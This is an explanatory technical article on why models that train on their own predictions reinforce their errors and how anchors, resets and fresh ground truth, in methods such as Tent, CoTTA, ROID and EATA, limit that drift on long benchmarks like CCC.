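# How anchors, resets and fresh ground truth keep self-updating learners stable

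## How a learner that trains on its own output reinforces its errors

Engineers normally train a machine-learning model once on a fixed set of examples, then freeze its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs) and put it to use. A self-updating learner keeps changing after that, using data or labels that it produced or influenced. For instance, an image classifier can adapt to fog by treating its own guesses about foggy pictures as correct, and a language model can practise on mathematics questions by using its own most common answer to each as the answer key. These methods are attractive because true labels are slow and expensive to collect, and the world keeps changing after training ends.

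Self-reinforcement happens when a model's own error enters its training signal and so becomes more likely. Three kinds of methods interrupt this process: anchors, resets and fresh ground truth. An anchor is any rule that continuously pulls the learner's weights or outputs toward a fixed or slowly moving reference, often the source model, which is the model before it began updating itself. A reset returns some or all of the weights to an earlier or fresh state in one step. Fresh ground truth is information about the right answer that does not come from the learner, such as human text, true labels or the result of a program's check. All three can reduce the learner's adaptivity, meaning how quickly and how far it can follow real change in its task or data.

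### The loop in four steps

The learner predicts an answer for a new input, turns that prediction into a training signal, updates its weights, and predicts again with the changed weights. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, write this down for an image classifier. A batch of inputs X_t arrives at time t, and the classifier left over from the previous batch, f_{t−1}, gives each input a label:

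Ŷ_t = f_{t−1}(X_t)

The update then searches for weights θ that make this label more likely, with an optional penalty R of strength λ:

minimise L(Ŷ_t, X_t; θ) + λR(θ)

L is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the label. The true label appears in neither line. If Ŷ_t is wrong, the update makes the same mistake more probable, and the updated model then makes the next prediction.

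An anchor constrains the update by adding the penalty R(θ) to the loss. This penalty is often the squared distance between the new weights and the source model's weights, so moving further from the source raises the total loss. A reset restores the source weights after the update and before the next prediction. Fresh ground truth changes the training signal by replacing Ŷ_t with a true label or the result of a program's check for some or all inputs. Engineers can also use it after the update, to test the new weights on trusted labelled data before keeping them. Only fresh ground truth gives information about whether Ŷ_t was right, because anchors and resets rely on the source model, including whatever it gets wrong.

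### One wrong answer, round by round

Suppose a language model faces a question with two possible answers, and gives the wrong one in 60% of its attempts and the right one in 40%. The training system samples many attempts, takes a vote, and rewards every attempt that agrees with the majority. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what one round of such training does. The usual objective is the expected reward minus a KL penalty, which is a charge for letting the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. With β as the strength of the penalty, the probabilities that maximise this objective have a simple form:

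new probability ∝ reference probability × e^(reward/β)

The majority answer gets a reward of 1 and the other answer gets 0, so each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose that β is 1, that unlimited samples let the vote always find the true majority, and that the current model serves as the reference in each round. If the wrong answer starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, the first round raises them to about 4.1, a probability of about 80%. The second round raises the probability to 92% and the third to 97%. The later votes add no information because they can only repeat the first result, but each one moves the model further toward the wrong answer. He and colleagues prove that the model converges on certainty in the initial majority answer, provided that the majority never changes and each update has some effect.

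The table follows the probability of the wrong answer when each kind of stabilizer joins the process.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote alone | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| Anchor to the first model | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Reset in round 4 | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% | 60% |
| Truth with weight 0.4 | 60% | 65% | 69% | 73% | 77% |
| Truth with weight 0.6 | 60% | 55% | 50.1% | 45% | 23% |

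Anchoring keeps the same formula but always uses the first model as the reference, instead of the current one. The odds of the wrong answer then cannot exceed 1.5 × e, however many rounds follow, so its probability rises to 80% and stays there. A heavier penalty lowers this limit (β = 2 would hold the error at 71%), but no value of β brings it below 60%. The anchor also limits correct learning. If only the true answer were rewarded, the anchored model would stop at 64% right, while a model without the anchor would reach 93% in three rounds.

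A reset erases the three rounds of reinforcement and returns the wrong answer to 60%. That is still a majority, so three more votes would restore the reinforcement.

Fresh ground truth changes the reward itself, which now gives weight w to the truth and 1−w to the vote. While the vote is wrong, the wrong answer gets a reward of 1−w and the right answer gets w, so the wrong answer's natural log-odds change by 1−2w per round. With w = 0.4 the change is +0.2, and the error still grows, but more slowly. With w = 0.5 the two parts cancel and the log-odds stay the same. With w = 0.6 the change is −0.2, and after three rounds the right answer has the majority. Both parts then reward the right answer, and the wrong answer's probability drops to 23% in the next round.

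Stabilizers can also interfere with each other. An anchor to the first model, added to the reward with w = 0.6, would stop the wrong answer's share at 55%. That is still a majority, so the vote would keep selecting it.

### Image classifiers that adapt in use

Much of the experimental work on this loop concerns test-time adaptation, the updating of a trained model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main concern of test-time adaptation as distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it later receives. Dust on a camera or changes in the weather can cause such a shift. In the most practical version of test-time adaptation, engineers have only the trained model and the incoming images, with no training data or labels.

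The simplest training signal is a pseudo-label, the model's own prediction treated as if it were the true label. *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* (2022) describes how the method picks the class with the highest probability and trains the model to raise that probability. If a classifier gives an image a 60% probability of belonging to the wrong class and 40% to the right one, training uses the wrong class as the whole target and ignores the 40%. Uncertain predictions like this one are the most likely to be wrong, and they also produce the largest updates. Engineers can discard pseudo-labels below a confidence threshold, but a fixed threshold that works for one kind of input is not enough for a sequence of several kinds.

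Entropy minimisation reaches a similar result without choosing a label. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c. A 60/40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two classes, and a 97/3 prediction has 0.13. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, made this quantity the only loss of their method. They observed that confident predictions are more often correct than uncertain ones, and reasoned that greater confidence should bring greater accuracy. The formula, however, gives 0.13 whichever of the two answers has grown to 97%. In their own description, "the model adapts itself to feedback from its own predictions".

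Tent works on one batch of images at a time and changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. It first replaces the stored mean and variance of each channel with those of the current batch. It then adjusts one scale and one shift per channel in the direction that lowers entropy. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model. Tent makes its predictions for a batch before the update, so an update affects only later batches. When Wang and colleagues let Tent change all the weights instead of only those in the normalisation layers, it never improved on the source model.

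Tent's first results were good. One test used CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five severities. At the highest severity, the source model's error was 40.8%. Pseudo-labels reduced it to 15.7% and Tent to 14.3%. But using the new means and variances alone, without any training on predictions, reduced it to 17.3%.

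Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested Tent, which combines a normalisation step with an entropy update, on 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Tent beat the source model by 13.3 percentage points on average, and normalisation alone beat it by 12.2, so self-training added only about one point. Each method also did worse than the source model in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly mild ones where the source model's accuracy was already at least 90%. These conditions were nearly the same for both methods, so self-reinforcement probably did not cause the losses.

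### Where real learners depart from the example

Self-training often helps, though the 60/40 example doesn't show this. If the right answer starts at 60%, it rises to 80%, 92% and 97% by the same arithmetic. Wang and colleagues report both an improvement and a decline using the same two collections of digits. For a model trained on photographs of house numbers, one pass of Tent cut the error on handwritten digits from 18.2% to 10.0%. For a model trained on handwritten digits, Tent raised the error on house numbers from 71.3% to 79.8%.

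However, a model can benefit from training on its own predictions even when most of them are wrong. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) took noisy photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and removed the 45% that the model initially classified correctly. They ran Tent on the remaining images, all of which the model had initially misclassified, and measured accuracy on separate images. Accuracy still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when no images were removed. The earlier example treats one question in isolation, but a real model uses the same weights for every input, so an update made for one image changes its internal representation of all the others. Press and colleagues found that, early in adaptation, these representations form tighter groups that stay close to those of the original training images, and accuracy improves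 even though many of the individual training signals are wrong.

Language models show both effects. He et al. trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confident output. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether it was right or wrong. But when they trained on six problems where the most rewarded attempt was usually wrong, two other problems went from wrong to right. The 60/40 example therefore describes the effect on the problem being trained fairly well, but it is not a good predictor of the effect on other problems.

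The example also assumes that each update reaches the optimum and that each vote draws on unlimited samples. Real updates move only part of the way, so the wrong answer's share takes more rounds to climb from 60% to 97%. Real votes also use few samples. With nine attempts, a model that is wrong 60% of the time still produces a correct majority in about 27% of votes. One such vote in the first round would cut the wrong answer's share to 36% and make the correct answer the majority, so which answer becomes fixed depends partly on early luck.

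Finally, only the model changes in the example, and it learns nothing useful, so a reset discards nothing of value. By contrast, a classifier that has adjusted to fog loses that adjustment when its source weights are restored.

### Collapse, and a benchmark long enough to show it

The early gains do not always last. When Press and colleagues continued entropy minimisation for up to 50,000 steps, the representations of the images stayed tightly grouped but moved away from those of the training images, and accuracy fell as this happened. Entropy cannot be used to detect the fall, because it stays low while the model remains confident.

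*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the pattern in a model small enough to follow by hand. The model has two classes of points in a plane and a classifier with two adjustable scales. If the shift in the data adds strong noise nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes, entropy minimisation first turns the classifier toward the useful direction, then past it toward the noise, where its predictions are confident and wrong. With weaker noise, the same loss leaves the classifier at the good solution.

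Hoang and colleagues show how a classifier can stop predicting whole classes. In their simulation, a classifier represents each of two classes by the mean and spread of the points it has assigned to that class, and the experimenters deliberately mislabel some points of class 1 as class 0. This shifts the mean of class 0 toward class 1. If the share of mislabelled points stays high enough for long enough, the classifier assigns every point to class 0. Hoang and colleagues define collapse as the point after which a model no longer predicts some classes that still occur in the data. Further updates cannot restore the missing classes because the model no longer produces labels for them, and the researchers conclude that only a full reset works. They also ran RoTTA, an existing adaptation method, through the CIFAR-10-C test set 20 times. It beat the source model in the first few passes but later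 fell behind it.

In *RDumb*, Press and colleagues use a broader definition that is more practical for comparing methods. Under it, adaptation collapse occurs when a self-updating classifier becomes less accurate than the frozen source model. The frozen model is a natural baseline because running it instead takes no extra computation. The comparison requires true labels, which a benchmark has but a deployed system usually lacks, so some methods track a symptom of collapse instead. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), which reports that adaptation can still collapse onto a few classes, periodically reclassifies a stored bank of items and measures the largest share that falls into a single class. Many papers call all of this "model collapse", a name that also covers the loss of quality or variety in generative models trained repeatedly on generated data.

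Collapse can be slow, so short tests can miss it. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw none in a stream of 256 batches. The usual long test for ImageNet models used about 750,000 images and ran through 15 corruptions in sequence, with abrupt changes between them. Some methods that looked stable on this test failed later. Press and colleagues built Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) to find such failures. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many. They are made from the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, so each photograph appears about 150 times on average, with different random crops and corruptions.

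Every image in CCC has two corruptions, each with a severity between 0 and 5 in steps of 0.25. Over the stream, one corruption fades while the other grows, so motion blur may gradually give way to random noise. The difficulty stays nearly constant. To achieve this, Press and colleagues measured the accuracy of a frozen ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 5,000 photographs under each combination of corruptions, more than 463 million corrupted images in all. They then chose sequences of combinations that kept the classifier's accuracy close to a target. CCC has three difficulty levels, three speeds of change (1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images per step) and three orders of corruptions, for 27 runs in total. The table gives the average accuracy over the nine runs at each difficulty level.

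| | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.51% |

The second and third rows differ mainly in the entropy update. The method that only computes new statistics for every batch carries nothing over to the next, so errors cannot build up, and it stays above the source model at all three levels. Tent also computes new statistics for every batch, but it carries its learned scales and shifts forward, and it collapses at all three levels. This is strong evidence that accumulated self-training, rather than the difficulty of the images, causes the collapse. However, Press and colleagues saw no collapse in a separate run of Tent on CIFAR-10-C, even after 100 million images.

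CCC remains a standard test of long-term adaptation, used for example in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026). Scores at its hard level need careful interpretation, because a method can beat the source model's 1.5% accuracy and still misclassify more than nine images in ten. CCC is also easier than many real streams in one respect, because it draws photographs at random and all classes keep appearing. A fixed camera may record only a few kinds of object for hours, and Hoang and colleagues note that such batches can slowly degrade a model.

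## Restoring random weights to the original model: CoTTA

Tent has no way to pull its scales and shifts back once they have drifted. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) proposed CoTTA, which pulls the weights back toward the original model and adds two measures that make the pseudo-labels more accurate. Like Tent, CoTTA needs only the trained model and the incoming images, but it updates every weight in the network rather than just the scales and shifts. They credit the pull toward the original model for making this possible.

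### One step of CoTTA

CoTTA keeps two copies of the network, and both start from the source weights. The student trains on every batch. The teacher produces the labels, and its weights follow the student's slowly:

teacher_{t+1} = α × teacher_t + (1 − α) × student_{t+1}

With the usual α of 0.999, each step moves the teacher 0.1% of the way toward the student, so one bad batch hardly affects the labels. Averaged weights also tend to give more accurate predictions than the latest weights alone, so CoTTA uses the teacher's predictions as its final answers.

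The second measure applies to unfamiliar images, meaning those for which the source model's confidence falls below a threshold. The teacher classifies 32 copies of each such image, randomly altered with changes such as blur, noise, flips and shifted colours, and the average of the 32 predictions becomes the label. For more familiar images, the label is the teacher's prediction on the unaltered image, because the alterations sometimes reduced accuracy there.

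The student then trains on the difference between its own probabilities y and the teacher's probabilities y′:

L = −Σ_c y′_c log y_c

This loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. If the teacher's probabilities are split 60/40, the loss pulls the student toward 60/40, so unlike Tent's loss, it does not reward confidence for its own sake. But the teacher's weights follow the student's, so an error in the student's weights reaches the labels after a delay.

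The last operation is stochastic restoration. After each update, every weight in the student has a small probability p of returning to its source value:

M ~ Bernoulli(p)

W_{t+1} ← M ⊙ W_0 + (1 − M) ⊙ W_{t+1}

M contains a separate random 1 or 0 for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Where M is 1, the weight returns to its source value W_0, and elsewhere it keeps its new value. Each restoration is a small reset, but because some weights are restored at every step, the restorations together act as an anchor.

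If each weight is restored with probability p at each step, the chance that it has not been restored after n steps is (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.01, CoTTA has restored half the weights at least once after about 69 steps, and at p = 0.001 after about 693. With 64 images per batch, that is about 4,400 and 44,000 images. Wang, Fink and colleagues report using 0.01 in all their experiments, while Press and colleagues used 0.001 in the longer test described below.

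### Results on short streams

The main test ran through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, with 10,000 images of each. The model received no signal when the corruption changed. The table gives error rates for the whole stream and at three points along it. Each of the last two rows adds one component to the row above.

| | Whole stream | Gaussian noise (1st) | Contrast (12th) | JPEG (15th) |
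|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 43.5% | 72.3% | 46.7% | 30.3% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 20.4% | 28.1% | 12.6% | 27.3% |
| Tent, running continually | 20.7% | 24.8% | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| CoTTA with the averaged teacher only | 18.3% | 27.2% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| + altered copies | 17.4% | 24.5% | 13.6% | 18.7% |
| + stochastic restoration | 16.2% | 24.3% | 10.6% | 17.3% |

Restoration made almost no difference at first and slightly raised the error on the second and third corruptions, but by the twelfth it lowered the error by three percentage points. A remedy for accumulated error should show this pattern. The drop in error from 20.7% to 18.3% is harder to interpret, because CoTTA has a teacher and also trains all the weights, while Tent does neither.

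On CIFAR-100-C, the same kind of test with 100 classes, CoTTA's error was 32.5% and Tent's was 60.9%. Tent's error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption to 90.4% on the last. Recomputing only the normalisation statistics, the simplest alternative, gave an error of 35.4%. CoTTA's average advantage over that method was only about three points, though it grew from 2.0 points on the first corruption to 7.7 on the last.

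Wang, Fink and colleagues also ran ten rounds of the same sequence of street scenes in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. Each method had to label every region of an image, and its score measured the overlap between predicted and true regions. CoTTA's score in fog was 70.9% in the first round and 70.8% in the tenth, while Tent's fell from 69.0% to 61.8%. But this whole stream had only 16,000 images, compared with 150,000 in the CIFAR streams.

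### Seven and a half million images

On CCC-Easy, whose runs are 50 times as long as the CIFAR streams, Press and colleagues measured 14.9% accuracy for CoTTA and 34.1% for the frozen source model. On the older ImageNet test of 750,000 images, CoTTA had scored 34.0% and the frozen model 18.0%. CoTTA's accuracy was already declining during that test, but the test ended before it fell to the frozen model's level.

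Lim and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 and found 17.5% for CoTTA and 33.9% for the frozen model. At the medium level the figures were 9.8% and 16.9%. At the hard level both were close to zero, with CoTTA slightly ahead at 1.5% to 1.3%.

Whether CoTTA helps does not depend only on the length of the stream. When Lim and colleagues cycled through four difficult corruptions 20 times, CoTTA's accuracy rose from 18.8% on the first visit to 37.2% on the last. CoTTA can also do worse than a frozen model on a short stream. In *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023) tried CoTTA on a vision transformer, a different network design from the one in the CCC runs. The transformer's error on the standard ImageNet-C sequence was 77.0% with CoTTA and 60.2% when frozen.

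They also alternated corrupted images with clean ones to see how much of the original skill survived. CoTTA's error on the clean images rose after every corruption. Stochastic restoration is explicitly meant to preserve the source model's knowledge, so this is a more direct failure than a low average score.

### Why a weak random pull can lose

The experiments establish that CoTTA can collapse, but they do not isolate the cause. What follows is an inference from a simplified calculation.

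Suppose wrong labels push one weight in the same direction by an amount u at every step, and restoration returns the weight to its source value with probability p. Its average distance from the source value then settles at u(1 − p)/p, which equals 99 steps of pushing at p = 0.01 and 999 steps at p = 0.001. Restoration limits the drift, but the network may fail long before the weights reach that limit. As a rough comparison, Press and colleagues found that ETA, a variant of Tent that skips unreliable and repetitive images, reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 steps and then declined.

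Drift can also reinforce itself, because the push on the weights grows as the labels get worse. If each step pushes a weight further by a fraction g of the distance it has already moved, then restores it with probability p, the average distance is multiplied by (1 + g)(1 − p) per step. It grows without limit whenever g is greater than p/(1 − p). At p = 0.001, an amplification of just over 0.1% per step is enough, and it compounds over the roughly 117,000 steps of a CCC run.

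CoTTA restores weights in the student, but the teacher makes the labels. A restored weight changes the teacher only slightly at first, so the next few updates may push the student back toward the teacher's faulty predictions. *CTTA-T* (2025), a method for adapting text models, applies the same random restoration to the teacher instead, putting source weights directly into the model that makes the labels.

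If the restoration were only too weak, a larger p would help. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) varied p on four streams, each repeated 20 times, in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*. Two of the streams change the style of the images instead of adding artificial corruptions. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and DomainNet-126 tests a model trained on photographs on other kinds of picture. The figures are accuracies.

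| Stream | Frozen source model | No restoration | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 56.5% | 52.7% | 56.0% | 53.7% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet-C | 18.0% | 53.5% | 52.8% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 48.9% | 50.5% | 35.6% | 41.8% |
| DomainNet-126 | 54.7% | 54.5% | 45.6% | 13.7% | 26.9% |

Raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced accuracy on all four streams. On ImageNet-C and DomainNet-126, CoTTA did better without restoration. Only CIFAR-10-C benefits greatly from a strong pull toward the original weights. These runs used one altered copy per image instead of 32, but that probably matters little, since Sójka and colleagues found that 32 copies did not prevent the decline either.

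So p = 0.001 can be too weak to stop the loop, while a larger p does other harm, plausibly because the weights of a trained network work together. Restoring a random selection of them creates a mixture of old and new values that existed in neither the source model nor the adapted model, and the student has to repair it while more weights are being restored.

### ROID: averaging with the source weights

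Marsden and colleagues use a smoother pull in their method, ROID. After each update, it mixes a little of the source model into the current one:

θ_{t+1} = αθ_t + (1 − α)θ_0

Here θ_0 is the source weights and α is 0.99, so every weight moves 1% of the way back toward its source value at each step. On average, this is the same pull as stochastic restoration at p = 0.01. After 69 steps, ROID has halved a past change in every weight, while CoTTA has erased it entirely in half of them. No weight jumps under ROID because it pulls all weights evenly.

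Marsden and colleagues tested several strengths on ImageNet-C, using a simplified version of ROID. The half-lives in the second column follow from α.

| Source weights mixed in per step | Half-life of a change | Error, ResNet-50 | Error, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 steps | 63.0% | 55.3% |
| 5% | 14 steps | 60.0% | 51.8% |
| 1% | 69 steps | 56.1% | 47.0% |
| 0.25% | 277 steps | 57.0% | 46.7% |
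| 0.1% | 693 steps | 58.4% | 47.4% |
| 0.025% | 2,772 steps | 60.1% | 47.9% |

Errors are lowest at a moderate restoration rate. Restoring too many weights removes useful adaptation before it can build up, and restoring very few loses the benefit of the source model.

ROID holds up far better than CoTTA on long streams. In the 2026 comparison by Lim and colleagues, it scored 49.9% on CCC-Easy, 40.5% on CCC-Medium and 12.5% on CCC-Hard, where adding resets later raised it further. Weight averaging is only part of the reason. ROID also updates only the normalisation layers, and it gives less influence to predictions that are uncertain or that resemble its recent average output. On sequences of changing conditions, giving those predictions less influence cut the average error from 52.6% to 46.1%, and weight averaging then cut it to 45.0%. Averaging helped much more when the images arrived sorted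 by class, cutting the error from 60.4% to 46.7%, but it raised the error by half a point when all the conditions were mixed together.

Besides limiting the harm from wrong labels, an anchor can keep a model from specialising too narrowly. Marsden and colleagues adapted a network to 40,000 images with a single corruption and then tested it on all the other corruptions. Stronger adaptation improved results on that corruption and similar ones, but worsened them on some of the rest and on clean images. The same thing happened when they trained with true labels. Weight averaging prevented most of the damage.

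Neither ROID's averaging nor CoTTA's random restoration distinguishes useful changes from harmful ones, so both keep pulling weights toward the source model even when conditions have changed permanently. Suppose a permanent scratch on a camera lens moves the best value of some weight one unit away from its source value. Training closes 1% of the remaining gap at each step, and the anchor then removes 1% of the distance from the source. The weight settles at about 0.50, however long the camera runs. With a pull of 0.1% it would reach 0.91, but a steady push from wrong labels could then also move it ten times as far from the source as it could with the 1% pull.

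### A teacher that never moves

Sójka and colleagues propose an "intransigent teacher" (IT) as a remedy. They set α to 1 in CoTTA's teacher formula, so the teacher's trainable weights stay at their source values. Its normalisation statistics still adjust to the incoming images as the original method prescribes. The student keeps training and now supplies the final predictions.

IT anchors the labels, whereas ROID anchors the learning model's weights. With IT, the student's errors can no longer enter its own training signal. The teacher still makes the source model's mistakes, but they do not grow as the student changes.

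Sójka and colleagues expand the formula for a moving teacher to explain why it fails. After n steps, the source weights' direct share in the teacher is α^n. At α = 0.999, this share is about half after 693 steps and less than 0.1% after 7,000, and the rest comes from past versions of the student. The full CoTTA method differs slightly because restoration keeps returning source values to the student, which passes them on to the teacher. In their simplest experiment, Sójka and colleagues left out restoration, used only CoTTA's loss with each kind of teacher, and measured the student's accuracy.

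| | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Moving teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Fixed teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |

The two teachers perform almost equally well after one pass, but the moving teacher then collapses. Since the loss is the same in both rows, this is the paper's clearest evidence that feedback through the teacher causes the damage.

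The researchers then added IT to four complete methods, including CoTTA and the related PETAL, which uses Fisher information to choose which weights to restore. They ran each method on five long streams with two batch sizes, making 40 combinations. The original methods finished at least one percentage point below the frozen model in 21 combinations, and the versions with IT did so in three. The researchers also counted the images that the source model classified correctly and the adapted model got wrong. This number kept rising with each repetition under the original CoTTA but stayed level when IT was added.

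Training may not be worthwhile even when the collapse is stopped. On CCC-Medium, IT raised the full CoTTA method from 8.3% to 26.3%, but using new normalisation statistics alone scored 27.3%. Across the other four streams, CoTTA with IT averaged 49.8%, compared with 51.1% when the student was not trained. Training did help AdaContrast, a method that also teaches the network to represent altered versions of the same image similarly. AdaContrast with IT averaged 57.1%, compared with 50.7% without training.

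IT can make the model much less able to adapt. It lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4% on ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, and from 82.2% to 68.6% on a single pass through CIFAR-10-C. In both cases the moving teacher had been learning useful changes. The student can still outperform a fixed teacher, and usually did in these experiments, but after conditions change permanently, its labels still come from weights that fit the old conditions.

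As a compromise, Sójka and colleagues updated the teacher only during the first pass through the data. With CoTTA, this recovered 9.6 points on ImageNet-C but lost 6.9 on DomainNet-126, where accuracy fell to 49.1%, below that of the frozen model. A teacher that moves ten times more slowly than usual did better than the fixed teacher over 20 repetitions but worse by the end of 100. The right choice therefore depends on how long the stream will last, which engineers seldom know when they deploy a model.

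## Protecting the weights that matter most: EATA and the Fisher penalty

CoTTA and ROID pull every weight toward the source model with the same average strength. EATA, another test-time adaptation method, pulls hardest on the weights that matter most to the source model's predictions. The idea comes from elastic weight consolidation, which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced for a different problem.

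### Elastic weight consolidation

When a network learns task A and then trains only on task B, it usually loses much of its skill at task A, because the new training overwrites weights that task A needs. Elastic weight consolidation adds a charge for moving those weights:

minimise L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_B is the loss on task B, θ*_i is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. F_i is the Fisher information of weight i, which measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on that weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

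*A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the usual definition of F_i:

F_i = E[(∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)²]

The derivative measures how fast the log-probability of label y for input x changes as weight i changes. Squaring it stops increases and decreases from cancelling out in E, the average over the data. Near the end of training on task A, ½F_i d² roughly estimates how much task A's loss would rise if weight i moved by a distance d. The estimate treats each weight separately, so it ignores the effect of moving two weights together.

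Suppose a network has two weights, λ is 1, and the data for task A consist of two images. For the last two rows of the table, suppose also that task B's loss falls by 0.1 for each unit that either weight moves.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives on the two images | +3 and −1 | +0.3 and −0.1 |
| Fisher information | 5 | 0.05 |
| Cost of moving the weight by 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
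| Where task B moves it, with the Fisher penalty | 0.02 | 2 |
| Where task B moves it, with equal springs | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Moving the first weight adds 100 times as much penalty as moving the second by the same amount. The network can therefore learn task B by changing the second weight and leave the first almost untouched. Applying the same average penalty to both weights keeps both close to their old values, even though task A hardly uses the second.

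Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same contrast in a real network. They trained it on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With no penalty, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight preserved much of its performance on the first task but kept it from learning the second properly. The Fisher penalty let it retain the first task and learn the second. They also trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game up to a maximum of 1 for human-level play. Under ordinary training, its total score stayed below 1. With the Fisher penalty, it learned several games but did not match ten separate networks.

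To find out why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on a single game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the values do carry information about importance. But noise confined to changes that, according to the Fisher values, should have had no effect was just as harmful as the concentrated noise. They concluded that their method too readily treats some weights as unimportant.

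### How EATA works without labels

In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this penalty to a model that trains on its own predictions. Like Tent, EATA minimises entropy and changes only the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers. Its full objective is:

minimise S(x) H(x) + β Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_0,i)²

H is the entropy of the prediction for image x, θ_0 is the source weights, and β is the strength of the penalty. S(x) determines whether the image contributes to training and how much.

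The Fisher values normally require labelled training data, which EATA does not have. Engineers collect a small set of unlabelled images that resemble the training data, and the source model labels each image with the class it predicts as most likely. EATA computes the Fisher values from these pseudo-labels once, before adaptation begins, and keeps them fixed. Niu and colleagues used 2,000 images and found that 300 were enough for stable results on ImageNet-C. A wrong pseudo-label can make the penalty on changing a weight too strong or too weak, but it does not push the weight in any direction.

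S(x) combines two filters. The first discards images with an entropy above 40% of the maximum, or 2.76 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The remaining images count more if their entropy is lower, so a completely certain prediction has about 16 times the influence of one just under the threshold. The second filter discards images whose predictions are too similar to a running average of earlier ones, since they would add little new information. On the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, the first filter cut the error from 71.6% to 65.7%, and adding the second cut it to 65.0%. Together they reduced the number of images used for training from 50,000 to 19,121.

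These filters remove uncertain predictions, which are not always wrong. A 60/40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67, so it easily passes the first filter and counts about eight times as much as one near the threshold, even if the class given 60% is wrong.

Niu and colleagues introduced the penalty mainly to preserve accuracy on clean images. They ran a model through all 15 corruptions without resetting it and tested it on clean images along the way. Tent's accuracy fell rapidly after the first three corruptions and eventually reached 0% on both clean and corrupted images. EATA's accuracy on clean images stayed close to its original level. In a shorter test, where the researchers restarted the model for each corruption, the penalty raised average error only slightly, from 51.9% to 52.2%.

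### Results on long streams

ETA is EATA without the penalty. The two methods share the same loss and filters, so comparing them isolates the effect of the penalty. The table shows their accuracy on CCC and on Concatenated ImageNet-C (CIN-C), the older test of 750,000 images. The first five rows come from Press and colleagues, and the last two from a rerun by Lim and colleagues in 2026.

| | CIN-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
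|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.23% |
| EATA, β = 2,000 (standard) | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| EATA, β = 100 | 46.7% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 3.8% |
| ETA, 2026 rerun | 43.6% | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.32% |
| EATA, 2026 rerun | 47.8% | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.82% |

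In the first study, the penalty raised accuracy on CCC-Medium from 1.1% to 35.4%, which is strong evidence that it can prevent collapse. Unlike CoTTA, EATA also beat updating the normalisation statistics alone at all three levels.

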